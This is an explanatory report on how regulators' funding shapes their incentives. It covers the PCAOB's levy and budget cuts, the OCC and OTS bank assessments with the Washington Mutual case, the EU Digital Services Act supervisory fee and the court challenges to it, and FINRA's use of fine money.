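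|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million |
| Accounting support fee | $374.9 million | $306.0 million |
| of which listed companies | $346.1 million | $280.3 million |
| of which broker-dealers | $28.8 million | $25.7 million |
| Staff at year end | 864 | 817 (planned) |
| Chairman's pay | $672,676 | about $323,000 |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | about $317,000 |

The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4% and the fee by 18.4%. The fee probably fell faster because the PCAOB had money left over from 2025, when it spent about 6% less than planned. The new budget is only 3.7% below actual 2025 spending, as acting chairman George Botic noted in his *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*.

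The White House also has some control over the PCAOB's money. Under Section 109 the fees are not public money, but the president's budget office still applies the automatic cuts of a 2011 spending law to them. The PCAOB must therefore set aside $20.6 million in 2026. In practice it loses nothing, because it gets back the $22.8 million it set aside in 2025.

The cuts may have been justified. Christina Ho, a board member who wanted deeper cuts, noted that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and that the PCAOB had underspent by an average of more than 7% a year since 2018. The Cato Institute argues more broadly that the fee provides "essentially unlimited funding with no meaningful oversight", because the SEC approved all those increases. Kara Stein, another board member, responded to criticism of pay by saying that Congress had deliberately allowed salaries comparable to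 the private sector's so that the PCAOB could hire people able to regulate a complex profession.

Cato's claim has been harder to defend since January 2026. The SEC approved rapid growth in the PCAOB's budget under one set of commissioners, then obtained a cut and halved the PCAOB chairman's pay under another, while the funding formula stayed the same. In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, a further cut of about 3% (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC must approve that budget too.

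The levy may still have softened the cuts. The PCAOB planned to reduce its staff by 5%, while the SEC's shrank by 15% during 2025. The SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, which oversees the PCAOB, lost about 40% of its employees.

### Appointments, dismissals and the attempt at abolition

The SEC also chooses the PCAOB's members. Congress originally allowed it to remove one only for serious fault, such as wilfully breaking the law or failing without good reason to enforce the rules. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that this protection was unconstitutional. The Court thought the president had too little control, because the president could not freely dismiss SEC commissioners and they could not freely dismiss PCAOB members. It left the rest of the act in place, including the fee. Since then, the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will, so a member who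 resists it over the budget risks losing the job.

On 30 January 2026, eight days after approving the budget, the SEC (2026) announced a new chairman and three new members, while three existing members left. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, retired in 2019 after forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms. His experience is useful for the job and doesn't prove that he will favour his old profession. But charging listed companies instead of audit firms cannot keep the profession's outlook off the board, because the levy doesn't affect who is appointed.

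Congress can go further than the SEC. In 2025 the House Financial Services Committee drafted a measure to defund the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC within a year (O'Bannon, *AICPA Comments on Proposed Defunding of PCAOB*). Lawmakers removed the provision from that year's large budget act before passing the act (CFO Dive, 2026). The provision would have moved audit oversight to an agency whose budget Congress votes on every year. Congress does not vote annually on the budget of the PCAOB or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but it can change how either is funded by passing a law.

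### Has less money meant weaker oversight?

Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting and writes a newsletter about auditors, told CFO Dive that the smaller budget would squeeze enforcement most. Enforcement had already fallen in 2025, before the cut. The PCAOB completed 37 actions that year, 27% fewer than in 2024 and the fewest since 2021, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

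The timing within 2025 suggests that the change of leadership mattered more than money. About 24 of the 33 actions about how a firm had performed an audit came in the first half of the year, and Botic became acting chairman around the end of July. This is weak evidence, because cases take a long time to prepare and the outgoing leadership may have hurried to settle its pending cases.

In 2026 the new board also proposed rescinding parts of a quality control standard adopted two years earlier, including a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Logothetis has said he wants firms' systems tailored to their particular risks and closer to the international standard, which is a reasonable aim. Still, the proposal would remove an outside check on the largest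 firms, similar to the one for which the profession withheld money in 2000, though the firms' money played no part this time.

Botic says the PCAOB's inspections improve audits, but he gave no measurements in his budget statement. When the board asked for comments on its strategy in 2026, he invited views on whether it should adopt a formal definition of audit quality, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026). Without an agreed measure of quality, the PCAOB's inspection results can't show whether he is right, because inspectors could find fewer faults if audits improved or if inspections became more lenient.

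Errors that companies later have to correct in their accounts would be a more independent measure. Comparing firms that the PCAOB inspects every year with those it inspects every three years would still be misleading, because the two groups differ in size and in the companies they audit. A researcher would need to compare similar audits before and after a change in inspections. The 2026 budget cuts could provide such a change, but Botic expected inspections to stay at about their recent level, so any effect on audit quality may be too small to detect.

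## US bank supervisors: when a firm can choose the supervisor it pays

A US bank can change the supervisor it pays by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates, whereas a listed company owes the PCAOB the same fee whichever firm audits it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings institutions. Both got their income from levies that rose with the assets of the institutions they supervised. Washington Mutual, which collapsed in September 2008, provided 12% to 15% of the OTS's income. A Senate inquiry documented the OTS's leniency in detail but had much weaker evidence that fees were the reason.

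### Charters and supervisors

A commercial bank determines its main federal supervisor by choosing a national or state charter and deciding whether to join the Federal Reserve System (Rosen 2005, *Switching primary federal regulators*). The OCC supervises banks with national charters. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that join the system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, supervises those that do not. State-chartered banks also have a state supervisor.

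Before 2011, a firm could also choose a thrift charter and be supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A thrift, or savings and loan association, must hold most of its assets in mortgage lending. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Congress created the OTS in 1989, after a crisis among thrifts, to charter and regulate them.

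A bank that dislikes its supervisor can apply for a different charter and keep its branches, customers and staff, whereas the owner of a nuclear reactor can't switch regulators.

### What a national bank pays

The OCC sets its own budget without an annual vote in Congress. The law lets it base its charges on a bank's assets, activities and condition, and on any other factor its head considers appropriate. It collects its main charge, the general assessment, every March and September. *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) gives the 2026 schedule.

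| Bank's total assets | Charge per half-year at the bottom of the band | Plus, for each $1 million above that |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2 million | $2,086 | nothing |
| $2 million to $20 million | $2,086 | $82.45 |
| $20 million to $100 million | $3,570 | $65.96 |
| $100 million to $200 million | $8,846 | $42.87 |
| $200 million to $1 billion | $13,132 | $41.11 |
| $1 billion to $2 billion | $46,020 | $39.57 |
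| $2 billion to $6 billion | $85,591 | $35.17 |
| $6 billion to $20 billion | $226,287 | $29.93 |
| $20 billion to $40 billion | $645,293 | $28.18 |
| $40 billion to $250 billion | $1,208,933 | $27.73 |
| Over $250 billion | $7,031,393 | $27.45 |

Every six months, a bank with $10 billion of assets pays the OCC $226,287 plus $29.93 for each million dollars of assets above $6 billion, which comes to about $692,000 a year. If the bank doubled in size, it would pay 86% more. A bank with $1 trillion pays $55.2 million a year and would pay almost exactly twice as much if it doubled. The largest banks pay nearly the same rate on every dollar of assets, so the OCC has a stake in their growth.

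The OCC decides how much of that growth to keep. In September 2025 it cut its rates by 30% on assets up to $40 billion and by 22% above that, the fifth reduction since 2017, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). It held rates steady for 2026 and then announced a further 25% cut for 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC to Cut Bank Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026). Together the cuts leave rates 42% to 48% below those of mid-2025, and the $10 billion bank will pay about $519,000.

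The OCC attributed its latest fee cut to its growing surplus, which had "notably surpassed and outpaced annual budgetary requirements in years prior". If the levy had been set to raise a fixed total, industry growth would have lowered the rate automatically. Instead the OCC, like FINRA with its rebates, collected the extra money and then chose to give some of it up. It also said that lower rates would support its efforts to draw new entrants into the federal banking system. Their main alternative is a state charter, so the cut is partly a way to compete for fee-paying banks. The OCC says it can still afford enough examiners, and if so, competing on price does little harm.

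From September 2027 the OCC will also charge companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a constant value against a currency such as the dollar. Their reserve assets will get a 35% discount. The OCC's income will then rise if the stablecoin industry grows.

### What a downgrade does to the supervisor's income

US supervisors rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. The OCC adds a surcharge of 50% for a bank rated 3 and 100% for a bank rated 4 or 5, because weak banks take more work to supervise. The surcharge applies only to the fee on a bank's first $250 billion of assets.

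Taken alone, the surcharge rewards harshness, since a lower rating brings in more money. The possibility that the bank will leave works the other way. Call the bank's normal annual charge *A*, the surcharge *S*, and the chance that a downgrade drives the bank to another supervisor *p*. After a downgrade the OCC can expect an income of (1 − p)(A + S) from that bank. This is less than *A* whenever

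p > S / (A + S)

The table applies this to a downgrade from 2 to 3 at the 2026 rates.

| Bank's assets | Normal charge per year | Surcharge per year | Chance of leaving above which the OCC loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.7 million | $0.3 million | 33% |
| $300 billion | $16.8 million | $7.0 million | 29% |
| $1 trillion | $55.2 million | $7.0 million | 11% |

The ceiling on the surcharge gives the largest banks the most leverage, because the OCC gains little by downgrading them and loses a lot if they leave. The calculation leaves out the cost of supervision. A bank rated 3 needs more supervision, which may use up the whole surcharge, and then even a small chance that the bank leaves outweighs the gain. But the OCC no longer has to pay to supervise a bank that leaves, so it loses less than the full charge. The calculation also holds only if another supervisor would accept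 a bank with a poor rating.

The OCC would lose revenue soon after a bank left. A bank that leaves between the end of December and the end of March gets back half of its charge for that half-year and owes nothing afterwards.

### Washington Mutual and the OTS

Washington Mutual was the largest institution the OTS oversaw. Senator Carl Levin said at a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2010 that it had about $300 billion in assets, $188 billion in deposits and 43,000 employees, and that its fees made up 12% to 15% of the OTS budget. The fees came to about $30 million a year, which implies a total budget of roughly $200 million to $250 million.

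Levin chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose two-year bipartisan inquiry ended with a 635-page report in April 2011. The subcommittee's staff obtained examination reports, internal memos and emails by subpoena and held more than two dozen interviews.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that OTS examiners repeatedly criticised Washington Mutual's lending practices, risk management, property appraisals and securities between 2004 and 2008. The examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies in that period, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011). The bank promised to correct them but did not, and the OTS took no enforcement action to make it do so until the bank was losing billions of dollars. The subcommittee described demoralised examiners and an agency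 that treated banks as its "constituents". HousingWire quoted the subcommittee's finding that the OTS showed "an unusual amount of deference" to the bank's management and relied on the bank to police itself.

The OTS also obstructed the FDIC, which would have to pay insured depositors if Washington Mutual failed. In 2006 the FDIC wanted to read the bank's loan files, to judge its riskier loans and decide how much to charge it for deposit insurance. The OTS, which received more money the larger the bank became, refused and told the FDIC to rely on the conclusions of OTS examiners. "The OTS must really be afraid of what we might come across," a senior FDIC official commented that September.

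These documents prove that the OTS knew about the deficiencies and did not force the bank to fix them, but they are much weaker evidence of its reasons. When investigators asked why senior officials had not been tougher, several people mentioned fees. One was James Vanasek, the bank's former chief risk officer, whose answer the subcommittee itself called speculation. He had worked for the bank that paid the fees and could only guess at what OTS officials were thinking.

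The subcommittee was also cautious about the ratings. It concluded that the OTS had rated Washington Mutual too highly, and it offered four possible causes without choosing between them:

- the agency's habit of giving way to bank managers;
- examiners who did not dare to lower the rating of the biggest thrift they oversaw;
- too much attention to the bank's short-term profits;
- a failure to analyse future risks.

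Fees are not on this list. The closest item is intimidation by the largest institution, but a bank's size and political connections can intimidate examiners even if it pays nothing. An examiner impressed by the bank's profits would not have needed a financial motive either. If OTS officials were protecting their income, they failed, because the collapse cost them their largest payer. The fee explanation therefore works only if officials were looking no more than a year or two ahead or did not believe the bank would fail. Either is plausible for the years before 2008.

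The OTS also supervised IndyMac, whose failure was one of the largest in US banking, and critics blamed lax supervision there too. If the OTS was lenient towards thrifts in general, Washington Mutual's share of its income can't fully explain why it was lenient towards that bank.

### Countrywide and the race to the bottom

The OTS also supervised Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, and the insurer AIG, both of which owned a thrift when they failed. Critics of the American system took such cases as signs of a race to the bottom, in which supervisors loosen their standards to attract firms and firms pick the most lenient supervisor.

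Thrift charters exist for home loans, so Countrywide, a mortgage lender, had an ordinary commercial reason to want one. Its charter therefore doesn't show that it was looking for leniency. Proving that would require evidence of how its managers compared the supervisors open to them, or of what the OTS offered them. An insurance company has a less obvious reason to own a thrift, but owning one doesn't prove that it wanted leniency either.

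The Cato Institute objected that the plan to merge the OTS into the OCC seemed to rest on little more than Countrywide's and AIG's thrifts and the failure of IndyMac. It pointed out that only the United States has real competition between bank supervisors, yet the crisis struck many countries. Northern Rock, a British bank that failed, had no choice of supervisor. This is a good argument against blaming the whole crisis on competition. It doesn't show that competition was harmless in the United States, since banks can fail under weak supervision whether or not supervisors compete.

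Many banking historians have thought that competition improves supervision, according to Calomiris (2009). On this view, a supervisor with no rivals tends to forbid too much, because its officials take the blame for failures and get no credit for useful loans. Letting banks switch supervisors limits that caution.

### What the quantitative studies found

A supervisor's leniency is hard to measure because banks are not spread among supervisors at random. If one agency's banks fail more often, the agency may be lax, risky banks may have chosen it, or it may oversee a riskier kind of business.

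*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave to the same banks, so differences between the kinds of bank each supervisor attracts do not affect the comparison. A state and a federal supervisor take turns examining many state-chartered banks. The law fixes the intervals, so a bank cannot choose which supervisor comes next.

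Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. According to press coverage of the study, the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades where it was the federal partner, and the FDIC made 65% where it was. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios (capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and lower returns on assets under federal supervisors. One likely reason is that federal examiners made banks admit losses sooner. More banks failed or got into trouble in the states whose supervisors were most lenient compared with federal ones.

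In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that regulatory capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. By 2013 they instead attributed the leniency to state officials' concern for the local economy and to differences in resources, and found no support for corruption as an explanation.

The rotation separates the supervisor's effect from the bank's, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fees, because state and federal supervisors also differ in their staff, training and closeness to local politicians. A state that charges its banks for supervision loses a bank's fees when the bank takes a national charter, and may lose a local lender's goodwill too, so leniency from fear of losing fees would look much like leniency from concern for the local economy. If officials go easier on banks in depressed areas, where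 more banks fail anyway, that could also explain part of the link between leniency and failures. The rotation covers only state-chartered banks, so the study can't measure how lenient the OCC or the OTS was.

State supervisors disputed the results. Their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, sent the researchers formal comments in March 2012 (CSBS 2012). Some state officials questioned the data and pointed out that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks. The Federal Reserve was one of the supervisors being compared, and the study found it to be the tougher one. The conflict of interest was real, but the researchers did not control the schedule of examinations. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study two years later.

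The best evidence that competition between supervisors can help comes from *Is Three a Crowd* (Rosen 2003), which studies why banks switched between the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, and what happened to them afterwards. If supervisors were racing to the bottom, banks would switch to take risks that their old supervisor had forbidden. Rosen tested this against another possibility, which he called the "quiet life", in which some examiners want as little work as possible and so discourage any change that would give them more to examine.

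His results favoured competition between supervisors on the whole. Supervisors seemed to specialise, and banks that were changing their strategy could improve their performance by switching to a supervisor that suited the new business. He also found evidence that switching let banks escape examiners who wanted to avoid trouble.

The comparison is weakened because banks choose when to switch. A bank may switch because it has a promising new strategy, which would have improved its performance anyway. Performance is also measured over only a few years, and a bank with dangerous loans can look very profitable for that long, as Washington Mutual did. Rosen published before the crisis and did not include thrifts. He studied the effects of switching, not of fees, so his results are compatible with a supervisor wanting to keep the banks that pay it. They suggest that it may sometimes keep those banks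 by being more competent.

A more direct test would compare banks whose fees changed for reasons unrelated to their risk. The OCC's September 2025 fee cut allows a rough version of this test, because it lowered fees by 30% for small and medium-sized banks but by only a little over 22% for the largest. If fee income makes the OCC more lenient, it should since have become slightly stricter with smaller banks relative to the largest. The difference between the two cuts is small, however, and supervisors keep their ratings confidential.

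### Growth, concentration and the power to leave

Washington Mutual's fees could have influenced the OTS in three separate ways. They are easy to confuse because one bank combined them all.

First, as the bank made more mortgages, its assets grew and so did the OTS's charges. This would have happened even if the thrift industry had consisted of hundreds of firms of equal size that could not switch supervisors. Charges that rise with assets give a supervisor a reason to welcome more lending across the whole industry. The effect would appear mainly in lenient general rules or slow responses to a boom. Critics accused the OTS of general laxity, which fits this incentive but also fits a belief that the boom was sound.

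The OTS's reliance on one large payer would have mattered even if the industry had not been growing. One thrift paid 12% to 15% of the agency's budget, so closing it or forcing it to shrink would have meant dismissing staff or charging other thrifts more. If the OTS feared this, it would have treated that thrift more favorably than small thrifts with the same faults. The subcommittee showed that the OTS was dangerously dependent on this payer, but it studied that thrift in depth and did not compare it with a matched group of small thrifts.

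Whether a bank can threaten to leave its supervisor depends on whether it has a good alternative, not on its size or on the industry's growth or concentration. This pressure should be strongest where switching is easy, and it affects decisions about individual banks, such as ratings and enforcement orders. Fixing the total levy doesn't remove the pressure, because when one bank leaves, the remaining banks pay more, which gives each of them a slightly stronger reason to leave too.

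A firm's ability to switch supervisors matters more when the firm provides a large share of its supervisor's fees. If Washington Mutual had exchanged its thrift charter for a bank charter, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) would have immediately lost about $30 million a year. The bank would not have needed to threaten to leave, because officials could calculate the loss themselves. The lack of a written threat in such a case would therefore be weak evidence that fees did not matter.

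### Why the levy outlived the OTS

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS, partly because lawmakers thought its lax supervision had contributed to the failures of Washington Mutual, IndyMac and Countrywide. In 2011 its federally chartered thrifts moved to the OCC, and the rest moved to other supervisors. Congress left the OCC's assessments in place, and federal thrifts now pay under the same schedule as national banks.

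Congress had some reasons to change the supervisor and keep the levy. The main complaint was about one agency's culture and banks' ability to choose it as their supervisor, and abolishing the agency addressed both. The OCC charged banks in much the same way but had not acquired the same reputation. Annual appropriations, the obvious alternative, would have let legislators restrict funding for bank supervision, as they had for the overseer of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A merger also makes the supervisor less dependent on any single bank, because a bank whose fees dominate a small agency's income provides a smaller share of a large agency's.

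Economists used the transfer as another test because it applied to every thrift, whether or not it wanted to move. They found that the new supervisors were stricter with the former OTS thrifts. These thrifts then increased their small-business lending by roughly 10% on average, mostly where they were well capitalised. This is evidence against the fear that stricter supervision always reduces lending. The mortgage crisis makes the comparison difficult because thrifts specialised in the loans that had gone bad, and the researchers had to adjust for that.

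Supervision became stricter after the transfer even though the thrifts that joined the OCC only switched from one asset-based levy to another. An agency's leadership and culture can therefore change its strictness a great deal while its funding formula stays the same. But the transfer did change the other two pressures. It moved the thrifts to larger agencies, where each mattered less to the budget, and it closed the agency that had been the most lenient alternative. Banks can still choose between national and state charters, and the OCC still loses their fees when they choose a state one.

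## The European Union's supervisory fee on large online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on illegal content and other harms online, puts the largest platforms and search engines under the supervision of the European Commission, the EU's executive. They can't choose their supervisor, as American banks can. The Commission charges them a levy with a fixed total, so its income doesn't rise when they gain users or make more profit. A firm pays nothing in a year that follows a loss. The total is hard to divide fairly, because some firms have a huge number of users and no profit.

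### Who pays, and for what

The Commission can designate a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. National authorities supervise the smaller ones. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the designated companies include Meta, Google and X from the United States, TikTok and Temu from China, and Zalando and Booking.com from the EU. In August 2026 the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine.

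*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* sets the yearly timetable. By 30 June, the European Commission publishes an estimate of the following year's supervision costs, including staff, outside experts and software. Providers send in their accounts by 31 August, and the Commission relies on the user numbers available on that date. It sends out provisional bills by the end of September, allows two weeks for comments, and sets the final fees by 30 November. Providers pay for the next year's supervision by the end of December.

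If the Commission spends less than it estimated, it must deduct the surplus from a later estimate. It adds any deficit in the same way.

### The calculation for one platform

The Commission first works out a basic amount *b* for each service:

b = C × UT / Σ(UT)

*C* is the estimated total cost, *U* is a coefficient for the number of users in the EU, and *T* is the share of the year for which the designation applied. Σ(UT) is the sum of *U* times *T* across all designated services. *U* is 1 for a service with 45 to 54.9 million monthly users and rises by 0.2 for each additional 10 million users, so it reaches 2 at 95 million.

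If supervision costs €50 million and Σ(UT) is 50, a hypothetical platform with 100 million users, designated all year, has a UT of 2 and owes €50 million × 2/50, or €2 million. If it had 50 million users, its UT would be 1 and Σ(UT) would be 49, so it would owe about €1.02 million and the other providers would pay the difference.

A cap then limits each provider's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If the provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the Commission uses the group's profit. The 0.05% is a maximum, although some press reports describe the fee as 0.05% of net income. If the invented platform made a profit of €10 billion, its cap would be €5 million, so it would still owe €2 million. A provider that made a loss owes nothing.

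The Commission divides any amount the cap leaves uncollected among the providers still below their own caps, again in proportion to *U* and *T*. If this pushes another provider up to its cap, the Commission repeats the step. For example, if loss-making firms account for 20 of the 50 units in Σ(UT), the firms holding the other 30 units must cover the €20 million that the loss-making firms would have paid. The invented platform's share of that €20 million is 20 × 2/30, or €1.33 million.

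| Circumstances | The platform's fee |
|---|---|
| No provider reaches its cap | €2.00 million |
| Loss-making firms hold 20 of the 50 units | €3.33 million |
| The same, but the platform's profit is only €6 billion | €3.00 million |
| The platform itself makes a loss | nothing |

The method assumes that the industry makes enough profit for the Commission to collect the full fee. The Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025, which required combined profits of at least €110 billion among the profitable providers. The regulation has no rule for a year in which profits fall short. The Commission therefore has a financial interest in the industry's profits only if they fall very low.

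### The totals, and who paid nothing

The totals come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) and its 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Charged in | For supervision in | Total charged | Actual cost | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | €45.2 million | €45.8 million | −€0.5 million |
| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2 million | €42.6 million | +€15.7 million |
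| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million | not yet reported | |

The EU's general budget paid for supervising the designated services before 2024, and it still pays for other DSA tasks (€3.6 million in 2025). The supervisory staff grew from about 36 full-time equivalents in the first reporting period to 81 in 2024 and 138 in 2025. Late recruitment explains about half of the large surplus for 2025. Providers paid the surplus in 2024 and will get it back as a deduction from the fees charged in 2026.

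X and Amazon were set to pay nothing in the first round, according to Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023), which relied on unnamed sources and preliminary figures. Amazon had revenue of $514 billion in 2022 but no profit. Pinterest also made a loss, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, confirmed that it would pay nothing. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were expected to pay about €31 million between them, or 69% of the total.

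It is harder to tell which providers paid nothing in the next two rounds. The regulation requires the Commission to report each provider's fee, but its annual reports give only the totals. Amazon has sued over its fee for 2025, which suggests that it now pays one.

Enforcement so far gives little sign that the Commission favours the firms that pay it. It issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, to X, which had probably paid nothing in the first round of fees. But in 2024 it made TikTok, which had paid, commit to withdrawing a rewards programme. Two cases can't rule out a bias, though the total fee is fixed, so the Commission had no income at risk in either.

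### Meta and TikTok go to court

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reported Meta's objection that loss-making companies pay nothing even if they have more users or create more work for the regulator. Meta also argued that the Commission should have looked at the subsidiary that runs its European services rather than the whole group, according to a Reuters report relayed by TipRanks.

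TikTok made five arguments, set out in the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). It contested:

- how the Commission counted users;
- the cap based on group profit;
- the transfer of uncollected fees to other providers;
- the staff costs included in the total;
- the procedure, which it said had denied it a proper hearing and adequate reasons.

The objection to the transfer points to a conflict in the DSA, which requires the fees to cover the Commission's costs, be proportionate to user numbers, and never exceed 0.05% of a provider's net income. Once a single provider reaches the cap, the Commission can't fully satisfy all three conditions. It kept the cap and full cost recovery and gave up strict proportionality. Letting the EU budget cover the gap would have kept the profitable firms' fees proportionate, but taxpayers would then have paid for supervising Amazon.

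On 10 September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled both companies' fee decisions on narrower grounds. Providers had counted their users in different ways, and some claimed confidentiality for their figures. The Commission had therefore used data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. It described the method in an annex to each fee decision.

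The judges accepted that the Commission could use a common method for counting users. Each fee depends on a service's size relative to the others, so the figures need to be comparable, and the rules let the Commission use any information available to it. But the judges objected that the Commission had set out the method in an annex to its fee decisions. The DSA requires it to lay down the detailed methodology for the fees in a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The court held that counting users was an "essential and indispensable element" of that methodology because the number of users largely determines the fee. The Commission must consult national experts before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can object before it takes effect, whereas an annex to a fee decision avoids that scrutiny.

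The Commission replied that it would have to update a detailed method every year, and that it needed to protect confidential business data. The court rejected both arguments because the Commission had not shown that its method was too detailed for a delegated act, and the annex didn't contain the confidential data.

Neither company received a refund. The court found no error in the obligation to pay, and it feared that immediate refunds could leave the Commission without the means to supervise platforms. It kept the decisions in force until the Commission replaces them, which it must do within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. The court did not rule on the cap or the transfer of uncollected fees, so the complaint about loss-making firms remains unresolved.

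### Since the judgment

The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and filed its appeal in Meta's case on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*). The judgments are not final while the appeals are pending, so the 12 months have not started. In February 2026, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission had made the counting method a lower priority. The delay is not reducing the Commission's fee income for now, because every provider paid its 2025 fee on time.

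By the end of March 2026, eleven cases over the fees were pending, and Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok in suing. The newer cases challenge the use of group-wide profit as well as the user figures, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

Whether a platform owes the fee can depend on how its users are counted, as a General Court judgment of 14 October 2026 shows. Stripchat had reported about 31 million monthly users after removing visitors who left without looking beyond one page. The Commission considered that its data already excluded such visitors, and counted about 62 million. Stripchat's figure would have kept it below the 45 million threshold, with no fee, while the Commission's gives it a coefficient of 1.2. The court held that the Commission could refuse the adjustment if it gave sufficient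 reasons, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). In November the Commission still had not adopted a delegated act on counting users, as Legal 500 also noted, so Parliament and the Council had no text to approve or reject.

### Users, revenue or profit

The UK instead bases its fee on firms' worldwide revenue. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, recovers its costs by charging firms whose revenue is above a threshold. These firms pay even if they make a loss, but a popular service with little revenue pays nothing.

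The table divides a cost of €6 million among three invented services, each with 100 million users. In the revenue column, firms with revenue below €1 billion are exempt, but this threshold is only illustrative.

| | Revenue | Profit | Fee by users alone | Fee by users with the EU's cap | Fee by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing platform | €5 billion | loss of €1 billion | €2 million | nothing | €0.55 million |
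| Established platform | €50 billion | €15 billion | €2 million | €6 million | €5.45 million |
| Non-profit encyclopedia | €0.2 billion | none | €2 million | nothing | nothing |

In this example the EU's method gives the same result as a levy on profit alone, although it starts from user numbers. If the established platform's profit fell below €12 billion, its cap would drop below €6 million and the regulator would collect less than it needs. A levy on revenue would still bring in the full amount.

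The case for considering profit is that it measures what a firm can afford. A start-up spending its investors' money to grow may struggle to pay a bill that an established company could pay easily. But technology firms often choose to run at a loss for years while they add users, and the harm that illegal content can do depends on how many people see it. A platform may need the most supervision while it is growing fastest, which is also when it is least likely to report a profit. OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, would pay nothing for its supervision after any year in which its group made a loss, and competitors such as Google would cover its share.

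Profit is also easy to dispute. Meta wants the Commission to use a subsidiary's profit, but a group can largely choose which of its companies reports the profit. The Commission uses the whole group's accounts, which avoids this problem but also counts profits from businesses and countries that have nothing to do with the DSA.

Revenue is harder to reduce through accounting than profit and appears earlier in a firm's growth. But a fee based on revenue treats a retailer with thin margins like a software company with large ones. Amazon, which paid nothing in the first round, would have been one of the largest payers. This hardly matters at the rates in the table, where the fast-growing platform pays about 0.01% of its revenue.

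User numbers reflect a platform's reach within the EU, and probably the regulator's workload, better than either financial measure does. But they ignore ability to pay, so a non-profit encyclopedia would owe as much as a commercial platform with the same audience. The litigation also shows how hard it is to agree on a count.

When the total is fixed, the tariff base determines only how much each platform pays. Under a fixed-rate levy, it would also determine how much income the regulator could lose because of its own rules. Requiring platforms to hire more content moderators would cut their profits, which would reduce the income of a regulator funded by a levy on profits but barely affect one funded by a levy on revenue. A regulator paid per user would lose little income from that requirement, but would lose more from an age limit that kept children off the platforms.

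## Who keeps the fines

Firms pay regulators fines as well as levies, and the two can give a regulator opposite incentives. A regulator funded by a fixed-rate levy gains when firms grow, while one that keeps its fines gains when it punishes them. Some regulators don't keep their fines, which can go instead to the rest of the industry, the government, a separate cause or the people a firm harmed.

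### FINRA: the regulator keeps the money

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, equal to about 4.6% of its operating revenue, and spent all of it, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Its budget assumes that it will collect no fines, its staff's pay does not depend on them, and it sets no minimum amount to impose. FINRA accounts for the money separately, and its board or the board's finance committee has to approve each use. The rules allow four:

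- technology and other one-off projects that improve FINRA's oversight or help firms comply;
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's own staff;
- projects that new laws, regulations or audits require;
- topping up reserves that have fallen too low.

In 2025 FINRA's board found $84.9 million of spending that qualified to be paid for with fines. The largest part, $27.7 million, was for tools used in examinations, investigations and disciplinary cases. Another $19.3 million was for market surveillance and transparency systems, and $8.8 million was for staff training. FINRA publishes this breakdown every year.

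These rules stop FINRA from planning around fines, but it still benefits from them. The qualifying spending exceeded the fines by $10.7 million, and FINRA covered the difference from its reserves and operating surplus. If it had not fined Robinhood $26 million, it would have had to cover $36.7 million. Much of the spending also paid for work that a regulator would probably do anyway, such as training examiners. Each extra dollar of fines therefore saved FINRA a dollar of its other money.

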